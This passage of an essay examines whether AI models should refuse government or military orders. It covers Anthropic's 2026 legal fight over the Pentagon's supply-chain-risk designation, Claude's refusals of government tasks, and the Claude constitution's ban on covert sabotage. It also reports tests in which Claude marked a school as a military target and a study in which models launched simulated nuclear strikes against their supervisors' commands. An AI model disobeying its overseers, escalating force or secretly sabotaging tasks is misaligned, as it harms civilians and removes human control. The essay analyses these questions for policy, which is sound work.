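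After the talks collapsed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, a label the government had normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record justifying the government's actions "slim" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

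On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

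The majority also counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges cited occasions when Claude had reportedly declined government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of the model after deployment, but the judges thought it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

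Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it.

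The two sides still describe the original disagreement differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Those limits would be much broader than the two in the company's petition. Freedom Bunker also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the limits made Claude useless to an army.

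The Pentagon has a sensible reason to want another supplier, since commanders need equipment that works when they give a lawful order, but it has a weaker case for blacklisting a company that stated its limits openly.

Anthropic's refusal was a limited safeguard. Its two conditions would not stop human troops from closing a legislature, though they would deny a president one tool for tracking opponents and one way of using force without soldiers. The Pentagon also remained free to buy from another supplier, much as an order can pass to a general's deputy when the general resigns. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That may discourage other suppliers from refusing, as a blocked promotion can discourage other officers.

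### Refusal by the model itself

Anthropic has also tried to make its models refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company wrote that people trying to do this have traditionally needed many others to cooperate, and that it wants Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Claude is supposed to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, it is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can still hold the person using the power accountable, and whether that person is acting openly.

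Anthropic's constitution for Claude permits a narrower kind of resistance than human officers have used. Anthropic wants Claude to object openly and decline to take part, but not to deceive the people overseeing it, sabotage a task or secretly hold back effort. This rules out the slow driving and late arrivals that helped in South Korea. The restriction is reasonable, because operators could not rely on software that sometimes pretended to work. But it also means that a president would learn of the refusal immediately and could switch to another system.

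A model may also fail to follow its developer's written rules. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals published simulated battlefield tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others. Refusals were rare, and Anthropic's models performed worst. In trials based on the Minab strike, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target 69 per cent of the time when told that the images were real. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said such uses were clearly against its rules. The tests covered targeting, so they do not show how a model would respond to an order against a parliament. But they suggest that models from competing companies can share a weakness. If so, buying from several suppliers would add less independence than it appears to.

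Software that disobeys also does not always use less force. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisors' commands. During the May hearing in Anthropic's case, Judge Neomi Rao called the company's model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That is a fair objection to relying on a model to refuse orders, and it applies equally to relying on one to obey them.

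### The missing mandate

Nobody elected Anthropic or Claude. Peter Feaver holds that civilians have "the right to be wrong". If generals may not overrule them, it is hard to see why a company's managers should be able to do so through software. A soldier who refuses an order has at least sworn an oath to the Constitution and can face a court-martial. Parsons wants people who resist lawful orders to accept punishment, but a model cannot be punished in any meaningful sense.

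A company can reply that declining to sell something is different from governing. That argument holds while the government has other suppliers or enough human staff. If an army could no longer operate without one company's model, the company could veto wars and border policy as well as self-coups. Its power would be much like the veto Turkey's generals once had over elected governments.

Legislators have a better claim than companies to set the limits. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their user orders them. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their user loyally without regard for the law, and considers the proposal especially important for agents working for governments. The limits would then come from statutes and courts instead of a company's values, which answers much of the objection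 about mandates.

Requiring an automated system to refuse unlawful orders doesn't settle who decides what is lawful. If the system must accept the Justice Department's opinions as binding, as Widmar reportedly thinks US troops must, the president's lawyers could make it comply by writing a memo that calls an order lawful. If it judges legality itself, it may refuse a lawful order in an emergency like the one in Los Angeles in 1992. A system that obeys every lawful order would also carry out the lawful but dangerous ones that Parsons thinks officers should resist.

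Simple rules would suit machines better, such as South Korea's requirement that the Speaker approve any entry by security forces into the National Assembly building. Software could require a code from the Speaker before a robot could enter. Legislators could write similar rules for courthouses and polling places. The president's engineers might still remove the check, but that would take an identifiable act by someone who knew the check's purpose and could refuse.

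Automated systems could also record who gave an order, when, and in what words. In the summer of 2020, by contrast, Washington's National Guard received mostly verbal instructions. These records would make a commander who obeyed an illegal order more likely to be prosecuted, and would protect an officer whose superior later denied what he had said. But President Yoon tried to have records deleted from military commanders' secure phones, so a court or the legislature would need to keep a copy that the president could not order anyone to erase.
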